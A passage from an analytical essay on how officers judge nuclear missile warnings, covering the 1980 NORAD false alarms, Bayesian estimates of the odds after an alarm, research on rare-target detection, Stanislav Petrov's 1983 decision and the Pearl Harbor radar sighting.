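If the officers knew this, their next actions are hard to explain. The Pentagon's duty officer called the first conference 14 minutes into the alarm and raised it to a higher level nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. That step automatically set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off and stayed in the air for several hours. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone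 knew there was no threat. This reading is generous but plausible. If it is right, the procedures gave officers no simpler way to close an alarm they did not believe.

The duty officer in Nebraska had no real choice about the bombers, because his instructions were to alert their crews on any indication of a missile attack. Brown defended the rule. The United States had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times in the 1950s and 1960s, but it now kept them on the ground, where a missile from a nearby submarine could destroy them. He thought the crews had to get ready at every warning, however unlikely it looked, and they often practiced starting their engines anyway. Such a rule makes sense when the precaution takes little effort and delay could be disastrous. It also means that the duty officer's expertise, however good or bad, played no part in the decision.

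This makes June 6 less embarrassing for the officer than it first appears. He knew that the system had produced nonsense three days earlier. According to a White House fact sheet in the National Security Archive, the posts had since set up a permanent telephone link so that one center could override another's false display. But his instructions still required the same response. The military later changed them to match what a sensible officer would have wanted to do on June 6. The Strategic Air Command would now normally wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning, or until the sensors that reported directly to the command also showed something.

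So the officers judged the data soundly, and the problem was mostly procedures that gave their judgment too little effect. But the evidence for their judgment is limited, because the June errors were easy to recognize. In November 1979, when the false data came from a realistic attack scenario, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway," according to the National Security Archive. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously in June if the fault had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis with Moscow.

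Two of the cues that helped the officers in June are also weaker than they look. First, the figures did not follow the pattern of a missile launch. The officers knew that pattern from tests and exercises, so they were comparing the display with what someone expected an attack to look like. If a real attack came in an unexpected form, the same comparison could lead them to dismiss it. Second, the figures differed between posts. In 1985 the auditors found that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically, so a real attack might also have produced different figures in different places.

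Hart and Goldwater saw part of this problem. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked what would have happened if a real attack had followed. The controllers might still have been looking for the fault when the warheads arrived. The senators thought checklists were essential in a real attack, when the pressure would be extreme, but doubted that anyone could write one for every case. They wanted a balance between checklists and sound judgment but did not say what it should be.

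Whether officers should depart from the checklist depends on what they have had a chance to learn. An experienced crew may well know more about equipment faults than the person who wrote the checklist, so there is a good case for letting officers depart from it when a fault occurs. Neither the crew nor the writer has any experience of a real nuclear attack, but the writer at least had time to think. However, an officer must choose between the checklist and his own judgment before he knows whether he is dealing with a fault or an attack.

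Crews could also become too ready to dismiss alarms. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored." Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained after the November alarm of a "complacency" about handling such incidents. Neither man had evidence that a crew had become careless. But a crew could not have learned from experience that it was dismissing alarms too readily, because every alarm it dismissed was false.

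### Crews that have tracked real attacks

The best evidence against treating warning officers as beginners comes from conventional war. On January 3, 2020, an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. Four days later Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at American and allied forces in Iraq, including those at Al Asad air base. Officers at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado gave the warning, using the same infrared satellites that would detect a nuclear attack on the United States.

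Crew members described the night in Air Force Times' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021). The satellites picked up the heat of the launches, which let the crew work out what class of missile Iran had fired and where the missiles were heading. Mariano Long, the mission commander, said that they "knew immediately" that this was the attack they had been expecting. They telephoned the warning to two military centers, which passed it on to the bases. As the launches multiplied, they dropped parts of their usual script and passed on only what mattered most. In this case, departing from the script under pressure seems to have helped.

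The missiles were in the air for about six minutes, according to General David Thompson in CBS News' *Buckley Air Force Base Played Key Role* (2021). The Space Force would not reveal how much of that time the crew used, because the figure might help an enemy. The squadron's commander, Brandon Davenport, said only that they had finished within half the time the rules allowed. Nobody died, but 110 people needed treatment for brain injuries.

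This account calls for caution because it comes mostly from the people it praises. The crew also had a lot of help. Davenport had made Iran the squadron's main concern months earlier, and after Soleimani's death the officers arranged the most accurate sensors to cover the region. An intelligence report had predicted an attack within a three-hour window that night, and commanders had already evacuated some of the troops. The satellite warning left some of those who stayed very little time. One patrol heard the radio alert, ran back to its vehicle and was closing the door when the first missile hit 100 meters away.

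Even so, this was a real attack, and the officers learned that their warning had been correct. Television reports and photographs of the strikes appeared on their big screen while they were still working. News of the casualties took longer, and Tasia Reed, one of the officers, went home that night without knowing what the missiles had done. The U.S. Space Force's *Gen. Raymond recognizes Team Buckley’s outstanding performers* (2020) records that in June the head of the Space Force brought the crew an American flag on behalf of a rescue squadron.

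The Al Asad attack was unusual mainly because the targets were American. Davenport said that the squadron had seen about 1,000 missiles in 2020, and Air Force Times noted that combatants were using missiles in Armenia, Yemen, Syria and elsewhere. The officers of 1980 had learned mostly from tests, but their successors see missiles fired in combat nearly every day and can compare their reports with what happened on the ground.

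Warning crews have had more intense practice since then. Iran fired large barrages at Israel in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 it went to war with the United States. On July 28, 2026, Iran fired no more than four ballistic missiles at US forces in what the American command in the region called a "surprise attack", and defenders shot all of them down, according to Global Times' *US forces intercepted Iran's "surprise attack" on American forces in Middle East* (2026). Other missiles that summer got through and killed American soldiers, as CBS News reported in *Iran is evading U.S. defenses to kill and wound American soldiers* (2026). Detection times for these attacks do not seem to be public, so it is hard to judge whether crews are faster than they were in 2020.

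The war also gave crews some experience of an enemy attacking the warning system itself, a more realistic test than any American exercise could have provided. Iran hit radars and satellite communications at American bases in the Gulf (Scanlon, *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, 2026). In August, General Whiting, a senior commander of US space forces, confirmed that key radars had been among the targets (Novelly, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*, 2026). Hart and Goldwater had expected a nuclear attack to begin in much the same way, with early strikes on the ground sensors.

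Responding to these attacks involves much of what a warning crew would do in a nuclear war. Officers have detected hostile missiles, identified the type, estimated the targets and sent out warnings within minutes, sometimes with many missiles in the air. The record for conventional attacks now includes both real attacks and false alarms, so someone with access to it could measure how well crews tell them apart. This is a serious objection to any claim that warning crews know only faults and tests, because they have shown that they can recognize an enemy's missiles in flight.

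The experience is much less useful for judging whether a nuclear attack has begun. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, not its warhead, and some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The crew at Al Asad could infer the enemy's motive from the news, but an unexpected launch toward North America might come with no such context. The size of an attack also means different things in conventional and nuclear war. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted a warning of five American missiles in 1983 partly because there were so few, but a real conventional attack in July 2026 involved only four.

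The consequences of a mistake differ even more. If a crew wrongly warns a base in Iraq, soldiers spend some time in a bunker. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction accordingly allows more false reports about missiles abroad than about an attack on the homeland. At Al Asad, officers succeeded by getting the message out fast. An officer who took the same approach to a possible attack on the United States might send a doubtful warning up the chain too readily, because the Iranian attacks would not have taught him how much longer to wait.

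## What follows when every past alarm has been false

Every warning of a missile attack on North America has been false, so an officer who predicted that the next one would be false too would very probably be right. But a commander needs to know more exactly how likely an attack is once an alarm has gone off. That depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, how often the system raises false alarms, and how often it would detect a real attack. The past false alarms are good evidence only about how often the system raises them.

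### How one alarm changes the odds

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. *What Are the Odds* (2018), which applies the rule to the risk of nuclear war, introduces it with a large urn of black and red balls in unknown proportions. Before drawing, a person has some belief about how common the red balls are, which statisticians call the *prior*. Each draw shifts that belief.

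An alarm leaves only two possibilities, attack or no attack, and for these the rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm if attack) / P(alarm if no attack)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how often alarms occur during attacks with how often they occur without one.

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose that the system produces three serious false alarms a year. A year has 52,560 ten-minute windows, so the chance of a false alarm in any one window is

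3 / 52,560 = 0.0000571, or about 0.00006

Suppose also that the system would detect 95 percent of real attacks. Then the likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.0000571 ≈ 16,600

An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 16,600. Whether to believe the alarm depends on the prior, the chance of an attack before it sounded. Suppose that in quiet times the chance of an attack in any ten minutes is one in 100 million, or about one attack in 1,900 years. The alarm raises that chance to about 0.02 percent, so the alarm is still almost certainly false. Now suppose that in a severe crisis the chance is one in 10,000, which gives a 13-day crisis about a 17 percent chance of ending in an attack. The same alarm then raises the chance of an attack to about 62 percent. The crisis prior has to come from a judgment about the enemy's reasons for attacking, because the sensors cannot measure it.

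The rarer false alarms have been, the stronger the evidence a new alarm provides. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm might lead to a nuclear launch. It lists two threat assessment conferences in each of three years from 1977 to 1983 and none in the other four, an average of fewer than one a year. At that rate, the likelihood ratio rises to about 58,000, and the crisis alarm becomes 85 percent likely to be real. Missile display conferences about possible threats were much more common, at 43 to 255 a year. At 255 a year, one such conference would multiply the odds of an attack by only about 200, leaving the chance of an attack at about 2 percent even in the crisis.

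The false-alarm rate may rise in a crisis, however. According to the *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues, a report from one kind of sensor could then be enough for a high-confidence assessment, and officers would treat the loss of a sensor to apparent enemy action as a sign of attack. Looser rules let more false alarms through. If they made serious false alarms ten times as common, the 62 percent would fall to about 14 percent. A president who had learned in peacetime how much to trust a high-confidence report would then trust it too much.

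### What a second sensor adds

If a second sensor's errors are independent of the first's, its report multiplies the odds again. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellites in the example. When both report an attack, their combined likelihood ratio is about 277 million, which makes an attack about 73 percent likely even in quiet times.

If two reports come from the same faulty source, the second is no further evidence of an attack. Once the fault has produced the first report, it will produce the second whether or not an attack is under way, so the second report's likelihood ratio is 1. The faulty chip of June 1980 was such a source.

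Most real systems fall between these extremes, and even a small share of common faults removes most of the second sensor's value. If one in every 100 false satellite alarms comes from a fault that also produces a false radar report, the radar's likelihood ratio is roughly 0.95 / 0.01, or 95, instead of 16,600.

| What the officer sees | Chance of attack, quiet times | Chance of attack, severe crisis |
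|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.02% | 62% |
| Second alarm, independent errors | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Second alarm, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| Second alarm, same faulty source | 0.02% | 62% |
| Second sensor working but silent | 0.0008% | 8% |

Ashton Carter, a physicist and later US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that redundant sensors might share a failure mode, according to the summary in *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018). *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, also covers both independent and correlated signals when an analyst must choose between raising the alarm and waiting for more information.

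The last row of the table shows why it was so useful to the Pentagon in October 1979 that a second radar had detected nothing. If a radar would detect 95 percent of real attacks, the lack of a detection divides the odds of an attack by about 20. But the radar has to be in a position to see the missile, and it has to be working, because a radar the enemy had just destroyed would also detect nothing.

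### What 3,000 harmless events can rule out

Suppose that someone draws 3,000 balls from the urn and every one is black. There may still be red balls, but they cannot be common. To find the largest share of red balls that is reasonably compatible with this run, statisticians ask what share *p* would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1 percent

Under the *rule of three*, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The command posts held more than 3,000 missile display conferences in eighteen months of 1979 and 1980, so the rule seems to show that fewer than one in 1,000 such conferences would involve a real attack.

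The rule assumes that every alarm has the same chance of being real. Most of those conferences dealt with routine events in peacetime, which are weak evidence about an alarm during a war in Europe. The four serious alarms are a fairer comparison, but the shortcut fails with so few cases. The full equation gives an upper limit of 53 percent on the chance that a serious alarm is real. Even if half of all serious alarms were real, four false ones in a row would not be very surprising.

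Nobody thinks that half of all nuclear alerts are real, because governments rarely have cause to start a nuclear war. People know this from politics rather than from counting alarms.

Counting years instead of alarms gives a tighter limit, though still a loose one. The United States has had missile warning radars for about 65 years without an attack, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance of an attack at about 4.6 percent a year. That is nearly 90 times the quiet-time prior in the example. If the true rate were that high, the chance of an attack after one alarm would be about 1.4 percent instead of 0.02 percent. The calculation still assumes that the risk was the same during the Cuban missile crisis as in an uneventful week in the 1990s.

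Barrett and colleagues used a Bayesian method to estimate the chance that a threat assessment conference would turn into a missile attack conference, and the chance that a leader would then launch. The method applies to events that have not happened in *n* opportunities, and it starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely. After *n* cases without an event, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 0.03 percent for 3,000 cases and 17 percent for four. With no cases, it is 50 percent, which reflects only the starting assumption.

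Assuming fewer false alarms raised the estimated chance that any one of them would escalate, because the officers would have a shorter record of handling them safely. This offset part of the benefit of having fewer alarms. The paper's median estimate for a launch by either the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm was 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The paper recommends giving more weight to the ranges than to any single figure.

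The starting assumption matters most when there is the least evidence. *Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons* also assumes that the event it studies has never happened, and shows how the answer varies over a range of starting frequencies. For missile warning, *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that the evidence may be so thin that "the figures may be fuzzy." Bayes' rule is still useful in that case because it shows which figures a conclusion depends on.

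### Where to set the threshold

A probability does not settle what to do. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, adds the costs of the two possible mistakes, a *miss* and a *false alarm*. The best policy is to act on a signal when

likelihood ratio > [P(no attack) / P(attack)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The probabilities on the right are from before the signal. Each cost is how much worse the wrong response would be than the right one in the same circumstances.

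This formula explains why it can be sensible to start bomber engines on a report that nobody believes. Suppose that starting them needlessly is a millionth as bad as losing the bombers on the ground. In quiet times the threshold is then 100 million divided by a million, or 100, so an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 16,600 is well above it.

For firing missiles, however, the threshold in quiet times would be about 100 million if a mistaken launch and a failure to launch were equally bad, far above what one alarm provides. In the severe crisis it would be about 10,000, and one alarm would be enough. If a mistaken launch were ten times worse than holding back during a real attack, the threshold would rise to 100,000 and one alarm would again fall short. The choice therefore depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. A president whose submarines could still retaliate later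 has less to lose by waiting, which raises the threshold further.

The detection rate of 95 percent in these examples is an assumption that cannot be checked against operating history. The rate is the number of real attacks detected divided by the number of real attacks, and there have been none, so it is zero divided by zero. Psychologists have a standard correction for experimental scores of 0 or 100 percent, which replaces 0 with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of relevant trials. It does not work here either, because *N* is zero. Engineers can measure how well sensors detect test launches and conventional missiles, but in those cases usually nobody was trying to blind the system first. The probability of attack that a computer reports cannot be checked against real attacks either.

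Uncertainty about the detection rate affects the interpretation of a silent sensor more than that of an alarm. If the true rate were 50 percent, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would fall by about half, and the chance of attack in the crisis would drop from 62 to 47 percent. A silent second sensor, however, would only halve the odds of attack instead of dividing them by 20. An officer who dismissed an alarm because the radar showed nothing would be relying heavily on a detection rate that nobody has measured in a nuclear attack.

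### People who rarely see the target

Officers do not use formulas to judge an alarm, and experiments suggest that people judge differently when what they are looking for is rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search displays for a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

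Even experts can miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast X-rays to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that cancer remained rare, at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same X-rays in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancer, and they missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, which may also have affected the results. But they would probably try harder with patients who seemed real, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

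*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell targets from other items, but it made them much less willing to say that a target was there. The threshold formula also gives a higher threshold for rare targets, because a lower prior requires stronger evidence. Raising the threshold becomes a mistake when people don't allow for how bad a miss would be.

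Caruso and colleagues also found that professionals did no better than novices, and that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that "no" was the right answer, as it does for warning crews. The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean weak results went unpublished.

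A warning officer, unlike a radiologist, usually does not have to find the target, because the system draws attention to it. But this help is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people first picked the item that looked most like the target and then decided whether it was one. The rare-target effect reappeared in the second decision, which is similar to an officer's decision about whether an alarm is real.

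People may miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a long search to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. If that holds for warning crews, rarity would be more dangerous on a quiet night shift than during an alarm, when crews are unlikely to be daydreaming.

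Few laboratory studies use targets that appear less than 1 percent of the time, but Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied a baggage-screening game that did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. These players had at least some chance of encountering the rarest items.

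Adding test targets to the work can help people detect real ones. When Becker and colleagues scattered 50 extra targets, with feedback, among 250 ordinary trials, people missed fewer of the ordinary targets. But they improved mainly on targets that looked like the test ones. Similarly, an exercise might help officers recognize the attack its writer imagined but do little to help them recognize a different one.

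### False alarms and lost credibility

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. The book also covers time pressure and efforts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that safety engineers contribute to the problem because they usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. Operators then meet so many false alarms that they may trust the system less, respond more slowly or stop responding.

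Later experiments support the effect but suggest it is modest. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the study had 354 participants and found a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size.

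Outside the laboratory the results are less consistent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports a 2009 finding by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

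Unlike homeowners and drivers, warning crews have some protection against the effects of past false alarms, because a checklist can make them act whether or not they believe a new one, as it did with the bombers on June 6, 1980. A president has no such checklist for deciding to launch, and may remember that earlier alarms were false.

Stating a probability in a warning seems to preserve trust. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants were more likely to believe and follow warnings that included one, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues that volcano alerts lose credibility fastest when people take them as yes-or-no predictions. NORAD already uses three levels of confidence, "no," "medium" and "high." Replacing these with percentages would be harder than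 it is in weather forecasting, because forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of days with and without rain, while NORAD has no real attacks to check against.

### Rare events learned from experience

People also treat a rare event differently depending on whether they have read about it or learned about it by trial. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes experiments in which some people see two buttons on a screen, each with its own unknown set of payoffs, and draw one payoff with each click. Others get a written list of the same payoffs and their probabilities.

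Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who read the probabilities tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who clicked buttons to sample outcomes tended to choose as if rare ones were less likely. Chance explains part of the difference, because someone who draws seven times from a button with a 10 percent outcome has a 48 percent chance of never seeing it. People also tend to give more weight to recent draws, which seldom include the rare outcome.

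Later work has qualified the finding but not overturned it. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the original result mainly concerned people's choices, so it does not necessarily show that they underestimated the probability of rare events. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap between description and experience even when the outcomes were equally likely, so rarity cannot be the only cause.

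If the pattern carries over to nuclear warning, officers would tend to treat the chance of an attack as zero, because none of the many alarms they learn from was real. Presidents would tend to give that chance too much weight, because they learn about nuclear attack from briefings, books and films. Nobody has tested this on either group, and an officer's training also includes a good deal of description. But the possibility is a reason to be careful when a president and a duty officer disagree about an alarm, since both may be looking at the same evidence.

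## Judging a warning by whether an attack would make sense

An officer who cannot check an alarm against another sensor can still consider why an enemy would attack now and in this way. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) reports that when the moon set off the Greenland radar on October 5, 1960, NORAD received a report of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. In the version told by a popular history site, Today I Found Out, in *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb a country while their leader was in it, and he called off the alert. Wright notes that accounts differ, and in some of them the staff simply checked the equipment.

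Slemon was judging *strategic plausibility*, which means whether the reported attack is one a rational enemy would plan, given its size, timing and political setting. He started from a belief about what Soviet leaders wanted and worked out what they would avoid. This is different from recognition, which would have required him to see a series of Soviet attacks and note where Khrushchev was each time. If his belief about Soviet leaders was wrong, false alarms could not correct it.

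Plausibility involves two judgments that are easy to confuse: how likely the enemy is to start a war now, and how likely a war, if it came, would be to start this way. In Bayes' rule, the first sets the odds before the alarm, and the second affects how much the alarm should change them. Slemon's question was about timing, while the best-known example of plausibility reasoning, from 1983, was mainly about the size of the apparent attack.

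### The alarm of September 26, 1983

Soviet radars gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to act on an American attack. To extend this to about 30, the Soviet Union added infrared satellites that watched the American missile fields (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The satellite system, Oko (an old word for "eye"), went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

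Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov spent most of his working time tuning Oko's software and had also written instructions for its staff. On the night of September 25, he filled in for a friend as duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow, as he told Libak (2004) in *Nuclear War*.

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a screen lit up with the word "launch." The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest." It then showed more missiles, until there were five, all identified as American Minuteman missiles. About 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked toward Petrov, who shouted at them over the intercom to get back to work. He telephoned the command post above his and blurted out that this was insane. The officer there, who had received the same alert automatically, told him to take it easy and do his job. After about five minutes, Petrov reported a false alarm, though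 he did not yet know whether he was right. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) he recalled realizing after 23 minutes that nothing had happened.

The probable cause was sunlight. One satellite, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometers up, and was in line with the sun and a missile field in Montana. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But high clouds have little air above them to absorb it, and near the equinox they could reflect it into the satellite's sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the number of apparent launches rose. Forden and colleagues worked this out from the geometry and said that the role of the clouds was a guess. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, in a different type of orbit, to view the same fields from a second angle.

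### What Petrov knew, what he inferred and where he was lucky

Some of Petrov's doubts came from real skill. He had watched many American test launches on the monitors, where each missile produced a bright, funnel-shaped trail that grew longer. That night he saw no trail. Operators whose job was to watch for missiles told him they had seen none either, though the rules put the computer's output ahead of their reports. Petrov had also noticed that the line between day and night was crossing the United States just as the satellite came into position, and he thought this might upset its calculations. Even the strength of the warning bothered him, because it had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure a signal could do that under those conditions. These doubts rested on his knowledge of a new and unreliable machine, which he had had years to learn, and required no theory about American intentions.

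Petrov also mentioned that the ground radars had detected nothing. This can't have helped much when he made his decision, though accounts of the incident often treat it as strong support. He decided within about five minutes, long before a missile could have risen into a radar's view, so the radars would have detected nothing even if the attack had been real.

Petrov's best-known reason was strategic. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told *The Washington Post*, in an interview quoted in a National Security Archive article. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives this as his main reason. The computer had identified the missiles as Minuteman IIs, according to the Sun Journal, and each of those carried one warhead. The Soviet Union had roughly 1,400 missile silos, so five warheads would have left nearly all of them able to fire back. But Petrov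 got his premise partly from his superiors, who had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, as Russia Matters notes. He was therefore comparing the screen with what his training had led him to expect.

The outcome also depended on luck. The clouds produced five flashes, but if they had produced 200, the same argument about size would have pointed to a real attack. Who was on duty mattered too. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders and would have passed on the alarm. Nine years earlier, he had told Libak that it was hard to know what others would have done.

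Petrov was never certain that the alarm was false. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in later interviews he put the odds at 50-50. Yet he told his superiors in a firm voice that the alarm was false, so his report did not convey his doubt.

When an alarm is as likely to be real as false, calling it false is partly a choice about which mistake would be worse. Petrov's interviews conflict on whether he saw it that way. He told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that he had not wanted to be responsible for a third world war. But in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), an Associated Press interview, he said he had no time to think about that and considered only how reliable the computer was. He told GBH (2017) that the decision was more gut feeling than logic. He gave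 these interviews decades later, after telling the story many times. They are good evidence of what he could have noticed that night, but we can't tell from them how much each reason counted.

### How much depended on him

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes Petrov's reputation as the man who saved the world. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The alert had gone up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. Even if everyone above him had believed the alert, Podvig says, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The leadership would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The article Podvig had earlier written with Forden and Postol called the incident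 "all but disastrous."

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, also played down Petrov's role, but thought the leaders would have waited for the radars rather than for explosions. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations likewise insisted that no decision could rest on a single system. But Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general cited by RFE/RL, said the danger was that Soviet leaders would decide to attack before the Americans did.

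Podvig's case is stronger on procedure. Kalugin described a fear of American attack, which does not show that anyone would have skipped the steps between an alarm and a launch. But procedures only set out what the leaders were supposed to do, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if their own duty officer had confirmed an attack. The evidence that Petrov alone prevented a war is therefore much weaker than the evidence that he judged the alarm well.

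### A real attack that somebody explained away

On December 7, 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were running a mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu. The Army had set it up there about two weeks earlier. Their shift ended at seven, but the truck taking them to breakfast was late, so they left the radar on for practice. At 7:02 an echo appeared about 136 miles to the north.

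Lockard thought the set was broken because the echo was so large that he mistook it for one of the radar's own pulses, he recalled in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*. He checked the equipment, found nothing wrong and concluded that the echo must be a flight of aircraft, the largest group he had ever seen on the screen. Elliott wanted to report it, and Lockard objected that the exercise was over but then gave in, according to the Joint Committee on the Pearl Harbor Attack's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr.*

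Nearly everyone at the information center had gone to breakfast. The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift. Driving in before dawn, he had heard Hawaiian music playing nonstop on the radio. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend in the bomber force had told him that the station did this to guide in bombers from the mainland. B-17 bombers were in fact due that morning, and the echo was roughly in the direction of San Francisco. Tyler told Lockard not to worry about it. The two privates tracked the planes to within about 20 miles of the island, then left for breakfast, taking the log because they were proud of such a distant reading. The Japanese attack began at 7:55.

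The radar crew had correctly judged that the equipment was working. Tyler misjudged the purpose of the flight without considering Japanese strategy at all. He had an ordinary explanation that fit the direction, the timing and everything he had seen before. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, he said of the plots on the center's board: "It looked to me like the usual thing."

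His superiors had given him little reason to look for another explanation, because many of them thought such an attack made no sense. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an article for American intelligence officers, recalls a general belief that Japan would not attack the United States because it could not hope to win. A military intelligence forecast from about that time considered Japanese cruisers raiding ships near Panama, but not Japanese ships approaching Hawaii. The strategist Thomas Schelling later wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable," in a foreword reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He thought Japan had poor odds in a war with the United States, but that the raid was hardly reckless once Japan had chosen war. The planners had treated doubts about whether Japan would go to war as doubts about how it would begin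 one.

### Judging the two officers fairly

Petrov and Tyler both dismissed a warning from a new system and had a harmless explanation in mind. Petrov won international peace prizes. Several boards of inquiry cleared Tyler of negligence, but people went on blaming him until he died in 2010. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known.

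A fairer comparison still favors Petrov, though by less. He knew his equipment well and had several signs that it was at fault. Tyler had almost no training, and admitted that he had very little idea of his duties. He could reasonably think that the planes were probably American. His mistake was to treat "probably" as settled when he could have picked up a telephone and asked whether the bombers were that close. This would have been a mistake even if the planes had turned out to be B-17s, and it is one the Army had made likely by leaving him there alone. (A call might not have saved much, since he testified that no fighters were standing ready.)

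Petrov's decision also had a weakness that is easy to miss because the alarm turned out to be false. If he thought the odds were even, the officers above him needed to know that. Had the missiles been real, his confident report of a false alarm would have misled them.

### Attacks that break the rule

Petrov's argument about size depends on what share of real attacks would start small. In the severe crisis from the earlier example, a single alarm made an attack 62 percent likely. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer. If only one real attack in 100 would start that small, a five-missile alarm lowers the chance of an attack to about 3 percent. If one in five would, the chance is about 40 percent. There is no history of nuclear attacks from which to judge which assumption is closer to the truth.

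A single missile is the hardest case because it makes little sense as a whole attack but could make sense as the start of one. A nuclear explosion high above a country could disrupt its radars and communications just before the main force arrived. Russian officers had to consider this possibility when a lone rocket rose off Norway in 1995. Waiting a few minutes for more missiles to appear is sensible, but the first explosion might prevent the sensors from detecting them.

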